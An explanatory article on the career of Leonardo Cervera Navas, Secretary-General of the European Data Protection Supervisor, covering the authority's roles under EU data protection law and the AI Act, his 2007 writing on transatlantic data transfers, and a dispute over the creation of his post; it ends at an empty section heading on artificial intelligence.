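# Leonardo Cervera Navas: career in EU data protection, from the European Commission to Secretary-General of the EDPS

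## Who is Leonardo Cervera Navas, and what is the European Data Protection Supervisor?

Leonardo Cervera Navas is a Spanish lawyer and European Union official. Since July 2023 he has been Secretary-General of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data and advises EU lawmakers on data protection. The EDPS website still listed him in that post on 3 December 2026. "European Data Protection Supervisor" is also the title of the person who heads the authority, Wojciech Wiewiórowski. Wiewiórowski takes the decisions, while Cervera Navas runs the staff.

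The outline of his career comes from *Leonardo Cervera Navas*, a biography on the EDPS's anniversary website. The month in the last line comes from Cornelia Riehle's *Adapting to New Challenges* (2023), which dates the announcement to 10 July.

- 1999: joined the European Commission, the EU's executive
- 2010: moved to the EDPS as head of its human resources, budget and administration unit
- 2018: became Director of the EDPS
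- July 2023: became its first Secretary-General

### What the EDPS does

Data protection law governs how organisations collect and use information about identifiable people. Every EU member state has an authority that enforces it against companies and public bodies in that country. Someone who thinks a supermarket or a social network has misused their data complains to one of these authorities. The EDPS supervises the EU's own administration, not companies. This administration consists of about 80 institutions, bodies, offices and agencies ("EU institutions" for short), from the Commission and the Parliament to small specialised agencies.

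The EU established the authority in 2004. According to Eunews, the first Supervisor was Peter Hustinx, from the Netherlands, who served until 2014. Giovanni Buttarelli succeeded him and served until 2019, and Wiewiórowski, who is Polish, succeeded Buttarelli.

Besides supervising, the EDPS advises EU lawmakers. Article 42 of Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for the EU institutions, requires the Commission to consult it on proposals and draft rules that affect people's data protection rights, but lawmakers are free to disregard its advice. On 16 February 2026, for instance, the Commission consulted the EDPS on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where developers can try out an AI system under a regulator's supervision. The EDPS (2026) responded with formal comments in early March.

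Suppose an EU agency under the EDPS's supervision collects CVs, references and interview notes when hiring. If a rejected applicant asks for a copy of the notes about them and gets no answer, they can complain to the EDPS free of charge. The EDPS can then demand an explanation from the agency. It can also open an investigation or carry out an audit without a complaint. If the applicants' files leak, the agency has to report the breach to the EDPS, normally within 72 hours.

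Under Regulation 2018/1725, the authority can reprimand the agency, order it to hand over the notes or erase data it should not have kept, and in a serious case forbid it to continue using the data. It can fine the agency only as a last resort, if the agency has disobeyed an order. The authority cannot give the applicant the job or decide whether the agency chose the right candidate. That question is for the agency's own appeal procedures, the European Ombudsman or the EU courts.

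### The Supervisor, the Secretariat and the Board

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, jointly appoint the Supervisor for a five-year term from a shortlist that the Commission draws up. Wiewiórowski's term began on 6 December 2019 and ended in December 2024, but the two institutions have not agreed on who should serve next. Euronews (2025) reported that the Parliament's civil liberties committee had voted for Bruno Gencarelli, a long-serving Commission official from Italy, while the member states wanted Wiewiórowski to stay for another term. The EDPS still described the selection as ongoing when it presented its annual report for 2025.

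Wiewiórowski has meanwhile stayed in office, as the law requires a Supervisor to do until a successor takes over. Ulrich Kelber (2026), formerly Germany's federal data protection commissioner, wrote in October 2026 that the Supervisor had now been only acting for two years, and that this damages independent authorities. The actual period was closer to 22 months. Kelber once had to stay on in the same way in Germany, where the law set a limit of six months.

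The Secretariat is the permanent staff, who handle complaints, carry out audits and draft the opinions issued under the Supervisor's authority. The organisation chart that the EDPS (2025) published in October 2025 shows Cervera Navas as head of the Secretariat, above units for supervision and enforcement, legislative consultation, communication and administration. The Supervisor appointed him, as the EDPS (2023) announced, and the Parliament and the Council had no part in the choice. The deadlock over the Supervisor's own post therefore does not by itself put the Secretary-General's post in question.

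The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is easily confused with the EDPS because their names are similar and the EDPS provides the Board's secretariat. The Board brings together the heads of the national authorities and the Supervisor. It issues guidelines and settles disputes between the national authorities so that they apply the EU's main data protection law in the same way. It does not supervise the EU institutions. The secretariat staff, who prepare the Board's meetings and papers, are on the EDPS payroll but take their instructions for that work from the Board's chair. The two bodies sometimes advise lawmakers together. On 20 January 2026, they gave a joint opinion on the proposal that became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

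### Five laws

The oldest law behind this arrangement is the 1995 Data Protection Directive. A directive sets goals that member states' national laws must achieve, and this one led to data protection laws and authorities across the EU. It placed no duties on the EU institutions themselves. Regulation 45/2001 later set rules for the institutions and provided for a supervisor, the EDPS, to enforce them.

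The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, replaced the directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. The Board started work the same day, replacing an older advisory group, the Article 29 Working Party. A regulation binds companies and authorities directly, without national laws to implement it. Like the directive, the GDPR doesn't cover the EU institutions, which have their own law, Regulation 2018/1725, adopted in October 2018 to replace the 2001 rules. It gives people much the same rights against an EU institution as the GDPR gives them against a company, and it sets out the duties and powers of the EDPS.

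Which law and supervisor apply depends on who holds the data, regardless of where. A CV sent to a bank in Alicante falls under the GDPR and the Spanish data protection authority, but one sent to the EU's intellectual property office in the same city falls under Regulation 2018/1725 and the EDPS.

The fifth law, the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Unlike the first four, it is a product safety law, modelled on EU rules for goods such as machinery and toys. It bans some uses of AI, allows "high-risk" systems only under strict duties, and requires openness about certain others. Its vocabulary also comes from product safety, which is why a data protection authority now has titles from that field.

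### The EDPS's roles under the AI Act

The EDPS's main title under the AI Act is market surveillance authority. In ordinary product law, this is the body that checks goods already on sale and takes dangerous ones off the market. Each member state names its own authority for AI. Article 74(9), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, gives the EDPS this role for the EU institutions, except the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. Article 70(9) also makes the EDPS the competent authority for supervising the institutions under the Act.

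The EDPS's powers include demanding documents and data, carrying out unannounced inspections, and ordering that an AI system be restricted or withdrawn, according to *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026), its plan for its AI role in 2026 and 2027. It can also fine an institution under Article 100 of the AI Act. On its page *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the EDPS invites complaints from any person or organisation with grounds to think that an institution's AI system breaks the Act.

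A notified body tests and certifies a high-risk system before anyone uses it, and in most fields it is a private testing company. Under Article 43(1), the EDPS does this for three kinds of system that EU institutions intend to use: remote biometric identification (picking people out at a distance, for instance by their faces), biometric categorisation, and emotion recognition. These systems do not need an outside certificate if the Act allows an internal check and the institution chooses one. Software that ranks job applicants by their CVs is also high-risk, but it does not need a notified body.

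The combination is awkward because if the EDPS certifies a face recognition system that later turns out to be faulty, it has to investigate a product it approved. The EDPS acknowledges this in its plan and intends to separate the two functions internally where necessary.

It is less clear whether the EDPS is also a notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies. The EDPS could have this role only through the definition in Article 3(48) of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out in full. Under that definition, a "national competent authority" is either a notifying authority or a market surveillance authority, and where EU institutions use AI, the term refers to the EDPS. Emanuele Parisini's *AI Act Preparedness at EDPS & EUIs* (2025) draws the natural conclusion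 that member states have to name two authorities, while the EDPS is the only one for the EU institutions.

The EDPS's *AI Act* page includes "notifying authority" among its titles, but the 2026 plan mentions only market surveillance authority and notified body. The difference probably matters little in practice, because the Act itself assigns the EDPS to certify the institutions' biometric systems, which leaves it few bodies to designate.

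Article 57(3) also allows, but does not require, the EDPS to run a regulatory sandbox for the EU institutions. The amendment of July 2026 gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole charge of many systems built on general-purpose AI models, but not those that EU institutions use. Recital 31 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 confirms that the EDPS still supervises these. If Commission officials use a chatbot, for example, the EDPS supervises it rather than the AI Office.

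All of this is in addition to the older work. In a speech to two committees of the Parliament in March 2026, the EDPS (2026) stressed that it remains the data protection authority for any personal data that goes into the institutions' AI systems. As an EU body that may use AI, it must also comply with the AI Act.

### What applies at the end of 2026

The AI Act takes effect in stages, and the July 2026 amendment moved several of them. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The transparency duties kept their date, as the law firm Cobalt pointed out. With the amendment in force since 27 July 2026, the timetable looks like this:

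| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI (Article 5); measures to improve staff's understanding of AI (Article 4, in a softer version since July 2026) |
| 2 August 2026 | General start date of the Act, including transparency duties (Article 50), such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
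| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the uses that Annex III lists, among them recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products under EU safety laws (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The EDPS already has its titles and can receive complaints, but the most demanding part of the law it will enforce does not apply for another year. Biometric systems cannot be certified yet either, because a certificate confirms that a system meets the high-risk requirements, which are not yet in force.

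If the agency with the job applicants uses software to rank CVs in December 2026, the EDPS can check whether the tool does anything that Article 5 forbids. Human oversight is one of the delayed high-risk duties, so the EDPS cannot yet fault the agency under the AI Act for overseeing the ranking poorly. If the agency installs the tool before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, the deadline for these duties may be as late as August 2030, assuming that an EU agency counts as a public authority for this purpose.

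Until then, an older law, Regulation 2018/1725, protects the applicant better. It applies in full to the data in the CVs, and its Article 24 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. An applicant rejected by the software without human involvement could already complain to the EDPS.

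## What did he do before he became Secretary-General?

### Education

Cervera Navas studied law at the University of Málaga in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and he has a master's degree in European law from the University of Granada. His July 2023 EDPS biography also lists a fellowship at Duke University in North Carolina and a postgraduate diploma in human resources management from Kingston University in the United Kingdom, without a year for either.

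He probably held the Duke fellowship, which was part of the Commission's EU Fellowship Programme, in the academic year 2007–08. According to an author's note from September 2007, he was going to Duke as a visiting scholar for "the upcoming academic year". The Kingston diploma is undated. It would have prepared him well for the personnel job he took in 2010, but he could equally have earned it while doing that job.

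### The Commission, 1999 to 2010

His official biographies don't list the units he worked in or the files he handled during his eleven years at the Commission. The best evidence for those years is the same author's note. It appears below *Growing U.S.-EU Privacy Clashes*, an article he and Jay Cline, an American privacy consultant, published in September 2007 in *The Privacy Advisor*, a magazine for privacy professionals. According to the note, Cervera Navas worked in the Commission's data protection unit until February 2005 and then in its copyright unit. The note gives no starting date for the data protection post, but 1999 or soon after would fit the biographies.

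The title page of the Article 29 Working Party's *Transfers of personal data to third countries* (2003) shows that a single directorate of the Commission's Internal Market department then handled services, media, data protection and intellectual property, including copyright. It also provided the secretariat of the Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that advised on the 1995 directive. If the directorate still covered both data protection and copyright in early 2005, he changed subject without leaving it.

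Much of the Commission's data protection work in those years concerned transfers abroad. Article 25 of the 1995 directive could block transfers of personal data to any country without "adequate" protection. The Commission approved Switzerland, Hungary, Canada, Argentina and a few smaller countries. For other destinations, it drew up standard clauses that a European company could put into its contract with the recipient. A multinational could also adopt binding corporate rules, an internal code for transfers between its own companies, but approval took years. There is no record of which of these files Cervera Navas handled himself.

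### Safe Harbor

The United States was the hardest case. The Working Party concluded that American privacy legislation did not justify a finding of adequacy, so any national authority in the EU could, in principle, stop data transfers there. More than $635 billion in transatlantic trade was at stake as of 2006, according to Greer's *Ensuring Compliance with the European Union's Data Protection Directive*. Greer managed the American side of the solution, the Safe Harbor Framework, at the US Department of Commerce.

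The Department and the Commission had negotiated Safe Harbor in 2000. Barbara Wellbery led the American team, opposite Susan Binns, the Commission director in charge of data protection. Cervera Navas had recently joined the Commission, but neither his biographies nor the 2007 article connects him with the talks.

An American company could join voluntarily by certifying to the Department that it would follow a set of privacy principles and let a third party handle disputes. The Commission then treated transfers to that company as adequately protected. A company that broke its promise risked action by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. About 1,300 companies had signed up by late 2007, according to Greer.

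Safe Harbor lasted until October 2015, when the EU's Court of Justice declared the Commission's decision on it invalid. The case arose from a complaint by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. The Court objected above all to American authorities' general access to the data and to the lack of any legal remedy for Europeans. Its successor, Privacy Shield, began in 2016, and the Court struck it down in July 2020. The Commission approved a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

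### The 2007 article

Eight years before that first judgment, Cline and Cervera Navas already thought that Safe Harbor had failed to calm transatlantic disputes, particularly those involving national security. They counted six kinds of data transfer that had led to clashes in the previous two years. Governments had caused the first three clashes in the table, while the other three were between American and European staff of the same companies.

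| Data going to the US | Why the American side wanted it | European objection |
|---|---|---|
| Airline passenger records | Counter-terrorism | Too many details, held for too long and open to too many agencies |
| Payment messages held by SWIFT, a Belgium-based banking network | Tracing terrorist money | A legitimate purpose, but a breach of EU and national law |
| Company files for use in lawsuits | Court rules of December 2006 on keeping and producing records, wherever they are | Companies copied files to American servers before any lawsuit existed |
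| Employee records | A single personnel system for the whole company | Too many people could see them, and some included health, race or religion |
| Health data from medical research | Tracing bad reactions to a product and reporting them to the regulator | Sensitive data, even with codes in place of names |
| Staff records of a takeover target | A smooth merger, prepared in secret | Employees had not consented |

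The two security disputes had just ended in compromises. The United States had required airlines to supply up to 34 pieces of information about each passenger, including credit card numbers, and threatened fines of up to $6,000 per passenger. It settled for 19 pieces of information. European airlines would send the data themselves, so American officials would no longer pull it from the airlines' computers. According to press reports, the United States had first demanded to keep the records for 50 years. Under the agreement, it could use them actively for seven years and keep them under tighter restrictions for another eight.

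In the SWIFT case, American analysts had to document the intelligence behind every search. An outside auditor and a European acceptable to both sides would check that each search concerned suspected terrorists. The United States could keep the data for at most five years.

Cline and Cervera Navas wanted a general rule in place of one-off bargains like these. They took the idea from Richard Thomas, then the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner. In a speech in March 2007, Thomas had suggested that Europe bring harm into its assessments: where a practice abroad did nobody any direct or material harm, regulators could perhaps relax some of the paperwork. The article turns this into a "Thomas Test". A transfer would automatically count as adequately protected, without any government certification, if it met three requirements:

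- A person independent of the interests at stake, such as an internal or external auditor, finds that the transfer serves a legitimate and lawful public interest.
- The data covers only the files, fields and period that this person considers necessary. The sender filters it inside the EU and makes it anonymous where feasible.
- The recipient protects the data to the standard of reasonableness that prevails in the EU or at the Federal Trade Commission, and can produce evidence of this on request.

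This test would not require anyone to tell people that their data was going abroad or to ask for their consent. Cline and Cervera Navas left out both duties on purpose because they thought the three requirements made the risk of harm from the transfer immaterial.

An American company might want the personnel files of its German subsidiary. German payroll records often show an employee's religion, because employers deduct church tax. If an auditor approves the purpose and has the religion field removed, and the parent company documents its security, the files can go to the United States without the employees hearing about it.

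This example may not pass, however, because the first requirement is a public interest, and a personnel database mostly serves the company. Read strictly, the test would exclude at least some of the corporate transfers it was meant to allow. A looser reading leaves nearly everything to the auditor, who may be paid by the company.

Cline and Cervera Navas acknowledged a more basic objection from some data protection authorities, which regarded the notion of direct or material harm as a "perversion" because fundamental rights deserve respect whether or not a violation hurts anyone. The Court of Justice later took a similar view in its 2015 judgment on Safe Harbor, which holds that an interference with private life does not depend on whether the person has suffered any adverse consequences. The Thomas Test also had no provision for the legal remedies that the Court found missing. Cline and Cervera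 Navas predicted well where trouble would come from, but the law then developed in a different direction from their solution.

The article carries a disclaimer that its opinions are personal and not the Commission's, so it is evidence of what Cervera Navas was willing to argue in public alongside an American consultant, not of EU policy. He and Cline had already worked together, winning the Barbara Wellbery Award in 2005 for proposals to bring different countries' privacy rules closer together. The award, an international privacy writing competition, was named after the American negotiator of Safe Harbor.

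### Head of unit at the EDPS, from 2010

His official biographies name no post for the time between Duke and 2010, when he moved to the EDPS. According to the July 2023 biography, he joined "as a manager". An earlier EDPS biography, on the website of the Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, gives his full title as Head of the Human Resources, Budget and Administration Unit. He came to run the office's staffing and money, while other units did the legal work of supervision and advice.

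The EDPS's *Annual Activity Report 2019* describes some of the unit's work, although he was already Director by then. That year the unit completed a competition for data protection experts, which produced a reserve list for recruitment. It also looked for more office space, launched a coaching scheme for staff and overhauled the handling of payments. Payment requests rose from 1,777 in 2018 to 2,653 in 2019. Recruitment was a large part of the job, since the EDPS's staff had grown by up to 75% during the five-year term that began in December 2014.

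The EDPS is too small to do all of this alone, so it buys much of its administrative support from larger institutions. In 2019 its service agreements with them came to about €3.9 million. It paid the Parliament over €1.1 million for its building and logistics, and the EU's translation centre about €1.3 million. The Commission's accounting officer and internal auditors also work for the EDPS. The head of the unit therefore spends a good deal of time dealing, as a customer, with institutions that the EDPS supervises, which is slightly awkward but unavoidable.

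The Málaga Academy of Sciences admitted Cervera Navas as its corresponding member in Brussels on 3 November 2017. One of the three academicians who proposed him was Ángel Sánchez Blanco, who had taught him administrative law at university. In his admission speech, he spoke about data protection as a fundamental right and described artificial intelligence as one of several threats to it. He began the historical part with the punched cards that the Nazi authorities used to record people's ancestry, and argued that this past explains why Europeans worry about what a state can do with computers.

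He also praised the GDPR, which was about to take effect, for requiring companies to handle data with care even if nobody complains or can demonstrate harm. This is very different from the Thomas Test. He may have changed his mind in those ten years, but the difference may owe as much to the occasion, since in 2007 he was making his own proposal and in 2017 he was explaining a law that his employer existed to defend.

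### Director, 2018 to 2023

He became Director in 2018, while Giovanni Buttarelli was Supervisor. He headed the Secretariat and sat on the EDPS's management board. According to the EDPS biography on the Sedona Conference's website, his two main duties were advising on data protection law and policy and coordinating the work that put the institution's strategies into practice. The advisory work brought him back to the subject he had left in 2005.

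The October 2021 organisation chart (EDPS, 2021) places the Director immediately below the Supervisor. The Secretariat then had five units. Three did the core work of supervision and enforcement, policy advice, and technology. The fourth was his old unit, by then under Maria Sanchez Lopez, and the fifth was the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board.

Buttarelli died in August 2019. Wiewiórowski, the Assistant Supervisor, took over in December, and his old post then ceased to exist under Regulation 2018/1725. The Supervisor no longer had a deputy of political rank, so the Director became the second most senior person in the office.

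The Director was also "authorising officer by delegation", the official who answers for the institution's spending. EU financial rules require this officer to set up the internal controls and sign an annual statement of assurance. In it, the officer confirms that the annual activity report gives a true and fair view, that the money was spent as intended, and that the officer knows of nothing unreported that could harm the institution. The Director would be personally responsible for a false or careless statement, whatever the Supervisor had decided about policy.

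In practice this meant many small decisions, some of which appear in the EDPS report for 2019. The Director named the people in each unit who could start and check purchases from 1 November that year. Around the same time, the person who checked samples of past payments for errors moved to the finance team, and would have been reviewing that team's own work if they had kept the role. The EDPS was so small that it struggled to find anyone else who knew the rules, so it postponed the checks until the second half of 2020. In February 2020 it found a replacement, whom the Director formally appointed.

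He was also financially responsible for the Board's secretariat, although he could not tell its staff what to write. The EDPS committed 92% of its budget in 2019, slightly above its target of 90%. It attributed part of the uncommitted 8% to the secretariat, because it had drafted the secretariat's budget before the secretariat started work and could only guess at its needs.

### Data protection "since 1999"

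By September 2007, Cervera Navas had been in the copyright unit for about two and a half years, so the July 2023 biography is not literally correct that he has worked "in the data protection field in the EU institutions" ever since he joined the Commission in 1999. His time away from data protection may have been as long as five years, depending on what he did at Duke and after his return.

He did keep up with the subject in the meantime. The *Call for papers for Barbara Wellbery Memorial Award in privacy* (2005), which DLB forwarded to a mailing list of internet researchers, gives 15 October as the deadline for the competition that he and Cline won that year. He had left the data protection unit eight months earlier. The 2007 article also dates from his time in copyright. On a generous reading, "working in the field" could cover this writing and his years of running personnel and budgets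 at a data protection authority.

Several conference biographies repeat the claim, among them *Mr Leonardo Cervera Navas*, a speaker's profile from 2024. They share much of their wording, so they probably derive from a text that the EDPS supplied and add no independent support. The version on the website of CPDP, a Brussels privacy conference, leaves out his five years as Director and goes straight from 2010 to 2023. The author's note of 2007 is better evidence for the early years, because it was written at the time and gives the month in which he left the data protection unit.

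## Why was the post of Secretary-General created, and what does its holder do?

Wiewiórowski created the post as part of a wider reorganisation, which he announced on 10 July 2023. In the EDPS press statement, he said the authority had to rethink how it worked because its tasks had grown considerably since its foundation and new technologies had increased the risks to people's privacy. These general reasons do not explain why the head of its staff should be a Secretary-General rather than a Director.

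According to the statement, Cervera Navas was to give the Supervisor strategic advice, oversee the EDPS's activities, coordinate its work, and help the Supervisor deal with others in the field, in the EU and beyond. He had already done much of this as Director.

Most of the other changes concerned the units below him. The EDPS divided its supervision work among three sectors (teams within a unit). One monitors police, justice and border matters, another handles complaints and investigations, and the third advises the EU institutions. The technology unit also got three sectors, for auditing IT systems, for anticipating new technologies and for the EDPS's own digital tools. A new task force on artificial intelligence reported directly to the Secretary-General.

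The Supervisor could decide all of this alone because Article 8 of the EDPS's Rules of Procedure, contained in the *Decision of the European Data Protection Supervisor of 15 May 2020* (2020), leaves the structure of the Secretariat to him. In October 2022, he amended these rules to replace "Director" with "Head of the EDPS Secretariat" and repealed the article on the Director's functions, on the ground that such details did not belong in rules of procedure (EDPS, 2022). Nine months later, he could therefore replace the post of Director with that of Secretary-General without amending the rules again. The amendment does not mention a Secretary-General, so it is unclear whether he already had the new post in mind.

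### The access-to-documents dispute

In a January 2024 request titled *Creation of a new 20.000 EUR/month post at the EDPS*, Allers (2024) asked the EDPS for all documents that assessed the need for a Secretary-General. He used AsktheEU.org, a private website that publishes requests for EU documents and the replies.

Allers's main objection was that the EDPS was too small to justify a post at AD 16, the highest grade in the EU civil service, with a salary that he put at over €20,000 a month. He thought the grade should be reserved for officials who run thousands of people, as in the Commission, the Parliament or the Council, whereas the EDPS had about 100 staff. Europol, the EU's police agency, had more than 1,400 staff and no Secretary-General. Frontex, the border agency, didn't have one either, and neither did Eurojust, which coordinates prosecutors, or the Fundamental Rights Agency. Allers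 would have preferred the EDPS to spend the money on two or three lawyers to work on AI.

The EDPS replied with a letter and several documents, but Allers found the answer incomplete. On 9 February he filed a confirmatory application, a formal request to reconsider. He had found no vacancy notice for the post on the EDPS's careers page or Twitter account, although the EDPS had advertised the posts of Supervisor and Assistant Supervisor on Twitter in 2013 and 2014. He concluded that nobody from outside the EDPS could have applied. He also asked how the EDPS had looked for the best candidates, given that the Secretary-General may have to stand in for the Supervisor.

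Cervera Navas himself signed the formal reply to this application. The reply dealt with access to documents, but the documents were about his own post, so it would have looked better if the Supervisor had signed it.

Later the same day Olivier Rossignol, the EDPS's head of communication, answered the factual questions by email. The EDPS had advertised the vacancy on a page for staff of all the EU institutions, because only senior EU officials were eligible. Two candidates applied, neither of them from outside the EU institutions, and the EDPS interviewed both. The post had cost nothing extra, according to Rossignol, because the EDPS had abolished the post of Director and its establishment plan had provided for an AD 16 post for many years. (An establishment plan lists the posts, grade by grade, that the budget allows an institution to fill.)

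Rossignol also gave three reasons for creating the post:

1. The EDPS needed to keep functioning if the Supervisor was temporarily unable to carry out urgent duties.
2. The head of the administration needed explicit power to take management decisions at the highest level.
3. The EDPS needed someone of suitable rank to represent it in dealings with other EU institutions.

### Which objections still stand?

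Allers was right that the EDPS never advertised the post to the public, but wrong to think that only EDPS staff could apply. The legal basis for not advertising it publicly was Article 29 of the Staff Regulations, the EU's civil service law, which requires an institution to look first among its own staff, then in the other institutions, and only then outside.

Allers had also asked how many of the candidates already worked at the EDPS. Rossignol instead told him whether any came from outside the EU institutions. Cervera Navas was one of the two candidates, and the other could have been an EDPS colleague or an official from elsewhere. The email also doesn't list the topics on which the Secretary-General had given strategic advice, although Allers had asked for them twice.

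Allers stated the salary correctly. The Official Journal of the European Union's *2024 intermediate update of the remuneration and pensions of the officials* (2024) sets monthly basic pay at AD 16 between €22,065.99 and €23,959.44, before tax and allowances, for January 2024, the month of his request. The lowest step comes to about €265,000 a year, or 3% of the €8.7 million budgeted for the pay of officials and temporary staff in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Section IX European Data Protection Supervisor* (2024), the EDPS's part of the EU budget. That section counts the Board's secretariat separately.

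Allers's staff figure is also about right if it excludes the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board. The Publications Office of the European Union's *EU Whoiswho Official Directory of the European Union* (2025) lists just over 140 staff in November 2025, of whom 36 work for the Board, leaving about 107. This count is approximate because the directory omits at least one head of unit, but it is close enough to support his figure.

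The "no additional costs" claim is only partly convincing. A place in the establishment plan allows the EDPS to fill a post at that grade, but doesn't mean that it was already paying someone at AD 16. The extra cost depends on the Director's old salary, which the email does not give. An official on the top step of AD 15 already earned the starting salary for AD 16, so the change could have cost nothing extra at first. For an official on the bottom step of AD 15, the difference would have been about €2,560 a month.

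Either amount is far below the €20,000 in the title of Allers's request, which weakens his point about lawyers. One AD 16 salary would pay for almost four lawyers at AD 5, the entry grade for graduates, where basic pay started at €5,673. But someone had to run the Secretariat in any case, and keeping a Director at AD 15 would have saved less than half of one such lawyer's pay. The EDPS has since also set up an AI unit, which had eight people in the 2025 directory.

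His objection about scale stands. Rossignol did not respond to the comparison with Europol and the other agencies. Rossignol listed new tasks for the EDPS, including seats on bodies set up under the EU's laws on data sharing, large online platforms and cybersecurity, and several roles under the coming AI Act. These new tasks are good reasons to hire more specialists, but they don't show that the head of the staff needed a higher rank.

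Another weakness of the first two official reasons is that the Director already had most of these powers. Under the 2020 rules, the Director stood in for the Supervisor in urgent matters, could sign binding decisions on the Supervisor's behalf, and chaired the weekly management meeting when the Supervisor was away. The Director could also appoint staff and authorise spending. The 2022 amendment removed the staffing and spending powers from the Rules of Procedure, so the EDPS may have wanted to restate them elsewhere, but it could have done so for a Director.

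The remaining reason for the post is representation. The EDPS has its own section in the EU budget, as the Parliament and the Commission do, and the most senior official in each of those institutions is a Secretary-General. The title makes Cervera Navas nominally their equal, which may help when the EDPS negotiates over staff or services with institutions many times its size. Whether this justifies the top grade is a matter of judgement.

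### Powers and limits

The October 2022 rules on delegation still apply. The latest amendment, the *Decision of the European Data Protection Supervisor of 18 July 2024* (2024), changed only Article 18, which covers the right to be heard before the EDPS takes a decision.

The Secretary-General must ensure that the Secretariat carries out the Supervisor's policies. Article 7 reserves the strategic priorities and policy documents for the Supervisor. Under Article 11, the Supervisor may delegate to the head of the Secretariat the power to adopt and sign legally binding decisions, but only after determining their substance. The Supervisor may also delegate the power to issue other documents, without that condition. Cervera Navas can pass either power on to a head of unit.

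If the EDPS finds that the agency in the earlier recruitment example should erase its notes on a rejected applicant, it first sends the agency a preliminary assessment and considers the agency's comments. The Supervisor then decides the outcome, and Cervera Navas may sign the order if he has been delegated the authority to sign it. He cannot decide by himself to issue a reprimand instead.

If the Supervisor falls ill or the post becomes vacant, the head of the Secretariat takes over only tasks that are "necessary and urgent to ensure business continuity". These would presumably include ordering a stop to a continuing leak of applicants' files, but not setting a new strategy for the EDPS. This power matters more now that there is no Assistant Supervisor.

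If Cervera Navas is also absent and the Supervisor has not named a replacement, the highest-graded head of unit or independent sector who reports to him fills in. The head of the Board's secretariat is not eligible.

Cervera Navas's authority over staff and money has been harder to trace since the 2022 amendment. Under Regulation 2018/1725, the Supervisor appoints staff. The second of the three reasons for the post implies that he exercises such management powers on the Supervisor's behalf, probably under a separate decision.

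### The units below him

The EDPS organisation chart, updated on 1 January 2026, shows eight units. The official directory groups them all under the head of the Secretariat.

| Unit | Head in January 2026 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision and Enforcement | Thomas Zerdick | Complaints, investigations and advice to the EU institutions |
| Policy and Legislative Consultation | Anna Buchta | Advice on draft laws, international cooperation |
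| Technology and Privacy | Luis Velasco | IT audits, new technologies, the EDPS's own systems |
| Artificial Intelligence | Sonia Perez Romero (ad interim) | The EDPS's work on AI |
| Governance and Internal Compliance | Luisa Palla | The EDPS's own compliance, records and archives |
| Information and Communication | Olivier Rossignol | Press, publications and events |
| Human Resources, Budget and Administration | Helmut Keller (acting) | Staff and finance |
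| Secretariat of the European Data Protection Board | Isabelle Vereecken | Support for the Board |

The rest of the Secretariat consists of the Office of the Secretary-General and a small legal service under Daniele Nardi. The Supervisor has his own one-member cabinet.

In September 2023, two months after the reorganisation, the EDPS organisation chart had no AI unit, and Cervera Navas had two assistants and two secretaries but no Office. Perez Romero was one of the assistants. By 2026 she was temporarily running both his Office and the AI unit, so the unit is unusually close to him.

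He has the least control over the Board's secretariat, which still answers to the Board's chair for its work. The secretariat's head takes part in the EDPS management meeting only when the agenda includes personnel, financial or administrative matters that concern the Board.

He also represents the EDPS in public. The EDPS's *Agenda* for autumn 2024 includes his keynote speech at an information security conference in Madrid, a talk on AI and law at a university there, and meetings with a delegation of Spanish data protection specialists, an adviser to the Hamburg data protection authority and a lawyer from the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Wiewiórowski held the meetings with members of the European Parliament and the head of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Judging by these entries, Cervera Navas spent more time with outside experts than with the other EU institutions, although the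 EDPS said it needed a Secretary-General to deal with those institutions. Routine meetings between administrators may not appear in a public agenda, however.

### A Supervisor two years past his term

The selection of the next Supervisor was already late when Wiewiórowski's term ended on 5 December 2024. The candidates' hearings slipped from November 2024 to January 2025. Euronews attributed this to delays in approving the shortlist, while the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that candidates and member states needed more time to prepare.

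The Parliament's committee then chose Gencarelli, while the member states chose Wiewiórowski. Gencarelli was the second choice of the member states' ambassadors, Eunews reported. Before its vote, the committee had asked the candidates about law enforcement, new technologies and how the EDPS should set priorities now that it has more tasks, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog*.

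Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland, which chaired the Council in turn, had the job of finding a compromise on its side. Denmark's attempt in November 2025, which Kroet (2025) described in *Denmark aims to break EU privacy chief deadlock before year's end*, failed. In *Decision on next EU data privacy watchdog head needed*, Newman (2026) reported that a senior EDPS official said in January 2026 that the choice mattered for the EDPS's "stability and authority". In May, Wiewiórowski (2026) referred to "yet another year of this prolonged term" in *Annual Report 2025*, a speech to members of the Parliament.

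There was still no agreement in October 2026, when Kelber complained about the delay. On 3 December, the EDPS website still listed Wiewiórowski as Supervisor. Ireland's presidency of the Council of the EU ends on 31 December.

Wiewiórowski's term as Supervisor has ended, but he stays in office until a successor arrives, so Cervera Navas did not become acting head of the authority. The next Supervisor could change Cervera Navas's job considerably. The Rules of Procedure mention only a head of the Secretariat, and the new Supervisor will be free to reorganise the Secretariat, as Wiewiórowski did in 2023.

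## What has he done and said about artificial intelligence?

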